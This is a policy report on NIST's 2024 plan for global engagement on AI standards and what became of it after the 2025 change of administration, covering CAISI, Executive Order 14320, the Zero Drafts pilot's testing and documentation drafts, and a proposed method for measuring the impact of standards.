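Four boxes in the text contain 21 "high-priority" actions for the federal government, with suggested lead agencies in brackets. NIST put itself down for 13 of them and the State Department for 11. The State Department has a part in all five actions on alignment, which fits its diplomatic role under the order. Examples from the three groups include:

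- **Standards work:** NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the Food and Drug Administration would put resources into standards projects that fit their missions. The National Science Foundation and NIST would promote international collaboration on early research.
- **Participation:** The National Science Foundation and NIST would encourage recipients of federal research money to take part in standards work. NIST and the State Department would translate key documents.
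- **Alignment:** The State and Commerce Departments would work with allies to include shared principles for AI standards in diplomatic statements. Together with the US Agency for International Development, they would also expand on successful cooperation between agencies, such as the use of standards attachés.

None of the actions has a budget, a deadline or a measure of success. Many begin with verbs such as "promote", "leverage" and "strengthen", and an agency could plausibly claim to have carried them out after a few meetings. The order had provided no money, and NIST could hardly commit other departments' budgets. But NIST could be more specific when it had funds, and that same month it offered up to $6 million over two years for a centre to support American work on standards for critical and emerging technologies in general.

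The only deadline NIST set for follow-up came from the order, which required a report to the President within 180 days. NIST's descriptions of this follow-up do not quite match. In the plan, NIST promised a report on actions "undertaken", meaning work done by then, but its catalogue entry refers to an "implementation plan" for actions that agencies "will take over the next 180 days".

The lack of measures may partly reflect a gap in research. NIST wrote that studies of whether standards work had mostly looked at individual cases. It cited its own estimate that one encryption standard had an economic impact of $250 billion over 20 years, and said that AI needed more explicit and quantitative assessments, covering more than economic effects. NIST published a report in 2026 that outlines a possible method for evaluating AI standards. But it could already have set simpler targets in July 2024,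 such as the number of federal experts on SC 42's projects or the number of documents to translate.

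## What became of the plan after July 2024

Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported that Donald Trump revoked Biden's order after returning to office on 20 January 2025. He did so that same day, two days before NIST's report on priority actions was due, and the revocation ended NIST's duty to write it.

In its catalogue, NIST had also promised an implementation plan. Neither document appears to be public. NIST left the promise in when it updated the catalogue entry on 8 April 2026, more than a year after the end of the 180 days that the implementation plan was to cover.

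### The 2025 edition

NIST reissued the plan in April 2025 as NIST AI 100-5e2025 and added it to the catalogue on the 29th. NIST describes the changes as "minor editorial updates". It lists Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts as authors but not Tabassi, and gives no reason for the omission.

NIST adapted the new abstract from a paragraph at the front of the July version. It removed the statement that the Commerce Department had developed the plan under section 11(b) of Executive Order 14110, and it kept the mention of the December 2023 request for information but no longer connected it to the order. It also removed the mention of discussing the draft with the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It kept the count of 57 public comments and the references to coordination with the State Department and the contribution of the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

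The references to the order were out of date, so there was good reason to cut them. But the consortium's discussion did take place, and omitting it makes the account of how NIST revised the draft less complete.

An abstract is weak evidence about the rest of a document. The July version had more sensitive passages further in, and changes to them would be hard to call minor. In a box on human rights, NIST wrote that the US government "remains committed to protecting human rights in all its activities", including work on standards. NIST also suggested USAID as a lead agency for three actions and recommended discussing standards within the AI Safety Institute's international partnerships.

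### Where the officials went

NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, became president and chief executive of ANSI, which had commented on NIST's draft in May 2024. ANSI's board elected her on 7 October 2024, while she was still director of NIST, according to ANSI's *Dr. Laurie E. Locascio Named President and CEO* (2024). She took up the post in January 2025, according to ANSI's *Senior Management* page, and ANSI (2026) still listed her in it in September 2026. She had moved from the government side of the standards system to the private side, which was expected to lead under the plan.

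Elham Tabassi left for Brookings. On 30 January 2025, Brookings announced that she would direct its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative.

Jesse Dunietz stayed at NIST and continued to work on standards. His slides for ANSI, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, list him as lead of the agency's AI Standards and Guidelines Group.

By March 2025, Howard Lutnick had succeeded Gina Raimondo as Secretary of Commerce and was considering changes to staff and programmes. That month, several industry organisations asked him in a letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), to make sure that NIST kept a "vital role" in AI. They also pointed out that NIST's AI work had begun in Trump's first term.

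### American standards as an export

Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, setting out a different approach to AI standards abroad. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), called for "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" to be adopted worldwide. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to set up an export programme. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular countries, and the government could support the packages it chose with loans and guarantees.

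The Secretary of State became responsible for writing a single federal strategy to promote exports of American AI technologies and standards, and for analysing technical barriers to trade that could hurt American products.

This is hard to reconcile with part of the plan. In July 2024, NIST wanted standards that people would see as neutral, "without favoring specific nations or technology solutions", because it thought neutrality would help adoption. A country that accepts a standard as part of a subsidised American package adopts it for a reason other than neutrality.

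The difference is partly in emphasis, since the National Standards Strategy that guided the plan was also meant to promote American competitiveness. Trump's order also does not define "American standards". The term could include international standards that Americans helped to write, but the order does not mention standards development organizations or consensus.

The White House released America's AI Action Plan on the same day. It contains more than 90 federal actions. NIST counted 31 that it was to lead and 15 that it was to support. One action is for the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in standards bodies to argue for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The 2024 plan had also relied on these two departments to work with allies, but the new aim is more openly competitive.

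The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), one of the plan's two guiding documents. NIST says in an online copy of the framework that a revised version is in progress. Some standards already refer to the framework, but foreign committees may be less willing to build on a text that changes with American administrations.

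### From safety institute to standards centre

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as CIO Dive reported. He is unlikely to have meant consensus standards of the kind in the plan, because companies are mostly free to ignore them.

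NIST's Information Technology Laboratory coordinates the government's part in AI standards. Despite its new name, CAISI is not where NIST does most of its work with standards bodies. In March 2026, NIST described the centre's work as evaluating American and foreign AI systems, testing for national security risks, and making voluntary agreements with leading developers for pre-release access to models. CAISI's work overlaps with the laboratory's because the centre also develops security practices and evaluation methods that could later be used in standards.

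CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. Chris Fall took over in April 2026 and had resigned by 20 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, NIST's director since 30 June, also became acting director of CAISI.

### What NIST continued

NIST remained the federal coordinator for AI standards, as it stated in a June 2025 flyer, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which does not mention the plan. In March 2026 it presented the plan's three tiers of topics at a public webinar, again without naming the plan. Energy use was still in the second tier, even though the White House had ordered climate change removed from the AI RMF.

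NIST also listed its contributions to projects in SC 42. Several match topics in the plan:

- an amendment on generative AI to ISO/IEC 22989, the standard on terminology
- a data format for reporting AI incidents, for which NIST provides the editor
- a series on testing AI systems, with two parts on red-teaming
- schemes for assessing conformity with AI standards
- a framework for teams of people and machines

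The plan may not have caused this work. The terminology amendment, for example, was already under way in July 2024. The last three items include subjects that NIST had considered unready for standardisation. NIST may have joined those projects to improve them or slow them down, since a federal agency has more influence inside a committee than outside it. In the same webinar, it encouraged Americans to form coalitions to "push back on ill-founded work".

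The plan's proposals for poorer countries are harder to trace. In the webinar slides, NIST did not mention human rights or low- and middle-income countries, and wrote instead about American "dominance" and combating adversaries' influence. It still wanted experts from varied places to take part. The slides suggest a change in priorities, but one slide deck is not enough evidence that every translation or training project stopped.

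### How Zero Drafts work

NIST's main new effort on AI standards is a pilot project called Zero Drafts, in which NIST prepares a thorough preliminary text, or "zero draft," before a standards committee starts work. CADE's *NIST launches AI standards ‘Zero Drafts’ pilot project* reports that NIST announced the project in March 2025 but had introduced the idea at its AI symposium in September 2024. The idea therefore dates from the Biden administration, within about two months of the plan.

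NIST describes the process in these steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks people which to choose, how broad they should be and what existing work to use.
2. For each chosen topic, NIST publishes an outline and collects comments.
3. NIST writes a full draft and revises it after more comments.
4. NIST submits the result to an SDO as a proposal for a formal standard.

For the pilot, NIST will send its drafts to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would have to propose each draft as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. The usual negotiations could then change the text a great deal. NIST would not control the result, though the first draft probably has a lasting effect on a standard's structure and vocabulary.

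People had told NIST that they needed some AI standards quickly and that more kinds of experts should help write them. The project is meant to meet both needs, even though wider participation usually slows a committee down. NIST hopes to collect many of the views beforehand, from people who would never join an SDO, so that the committee can agree sooner.

Zero Drafts is closely related to the plan in substance, but NIST does not present it as a way of carrying out the plan. Neither the project page nor the foreword to the first full draft mentions the plan. NIST initially offered four topics, all with counterparts in the plan's top tier: documentation, TEVV, terminology for AI system designs, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. It chose the first two, partly because of comments, and adjusted them to limit overlap with existing projects.

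### The testing outline

NIST published an outline for the TEVV draft in 2025 and took comments until 12 September. NIST's *Outline* (2025) defines "evaluation", its broadest term, as determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification is evaluation against a specification, and validation is evaluation against the needs of a particular use. An AI system for scheduling hospital staff could therefore pass verification because it does everything in the contract, but fail validation because the contract overlooked night shifts. Testing is a method of evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure.

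These distinctions matter because developers and buyers know different things. A developer can verify a model against its specification without knowing the customer, but validating it requires knowing who will use the system and how. NIST also warned that evaluators often cannot test the parts of an AI system separately, and that many findings will be probabilities.

The outline is less ambitious than the plan's ranking of TEVV might suggest. The proposed draft would help organisations choose an approach, but it would not supply the metrics NIST had hoped for and would mostly leave specific methods to an appendix. NIST thought the field was moving too fast for anything more technical. Such a standard could make test reports easier to compare, but it would not specify what error rate a committee should require.

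When NIST last updated the project page, on 30 July 2026, the TEVV draft was still at the outline stage. NIST had made more progress on another testing document, NIST AI 200-2, which was still unpublished when the plan cited it. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST released a public draft in August 2026 that sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations.

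### The documentation draft

The other pilot topic concerns what developers should tell the public about their datasets and models. NIST considered covering whole AI systems too, but dropped them in September 2025. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) explains that researchers had studied system documentation less thoroughly and fewer organisations had tried it.

The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the outline and praised the process as "thoughtful and inclusive" (Richards, 2025). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the outline omitted systems. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and said it had found several research frameworks for documenting systems.

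NIST kept the narrower scope in the first full draft, released in July 2026. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, define a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes, for example, a separate filter that blocks harmful answers before the user sees them. They acknowledge that developers often ship such filters with a model, but say NIST found no principled way to include some components and not others.

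Both sides have a reasonable case. NIST is following the plan's advice not to standardise ahead of the science. But people use models as part of larger systems, and a well-documented model may behave quite differently once a company has added filters, search tools and instructions. The standard would probably be most useful to developers who build on other people's models, and less useful to someone affected by a finished product.

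The draft contains templates for describing datasets and models, and advice on organising the work. Organisations can extend the templates with "profiles" for particular settings. An assessor could check a document against the templates, which fits the plan's suggestion that standards should make conformity assessment easier. Amironesei and Dunietz stress that "shall" in the draft has no regulatory force and only states what a voluntary adopter must do to claim conformity.

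They also discuss the drawbacks of openness. For example, details of a model's test results can help a customer decide whether to use it, but can also help an attacker. Longer documents take more work to keep up to date.

Comments closed on 16 September 2026. NIST said the next revision might be the final one, but it does not appear to have published that revision or submitted the draft to INCITS/AI. NIST took sixteen months from the project's launch to produce one full draft, and the formal process has not begun. Zero Drafts could still save time overall if SC 42 reaches agreement unusually fast.

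### A way to measure the effects

The plan had called for better evidence on whether standards work. Julia Lane, a professor at New York University, proposed a method in a paper for NIST that cites the plan repeatedly. Dunietz, Tabassi and Roberts were among those who commented on it. In November 2024, NIST approved the paper for release as a public draft.

Lane (2024), in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, would evaluate a standard like a medical treatment or a social programme, by comparing organisations that adopted it with similar ones that did not and looking for differences in innovation and trust. A randomised trial would be best but is often impossible, in which case the evaluator would have to construct a fair comparison group.

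That is difficult when standards are voluntary. The firms that help write a standard and adopt it early may already be more innovative than the rest, in which case a simple comparison would overstate the standard's effect. Products also tend to rely on several standards, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one. A result from one industry may not apply to another.

Lane saw an advantage in the slow pace of AI standards. Because the technology usually comes first, researchers can measure how firms perform before a standard exists and again after they adopt it. She recommended starting to design evaluations and collect data on the plan's urgent topics while committees were still writing the standards. There is still time to do this for the two Zero Drafts.
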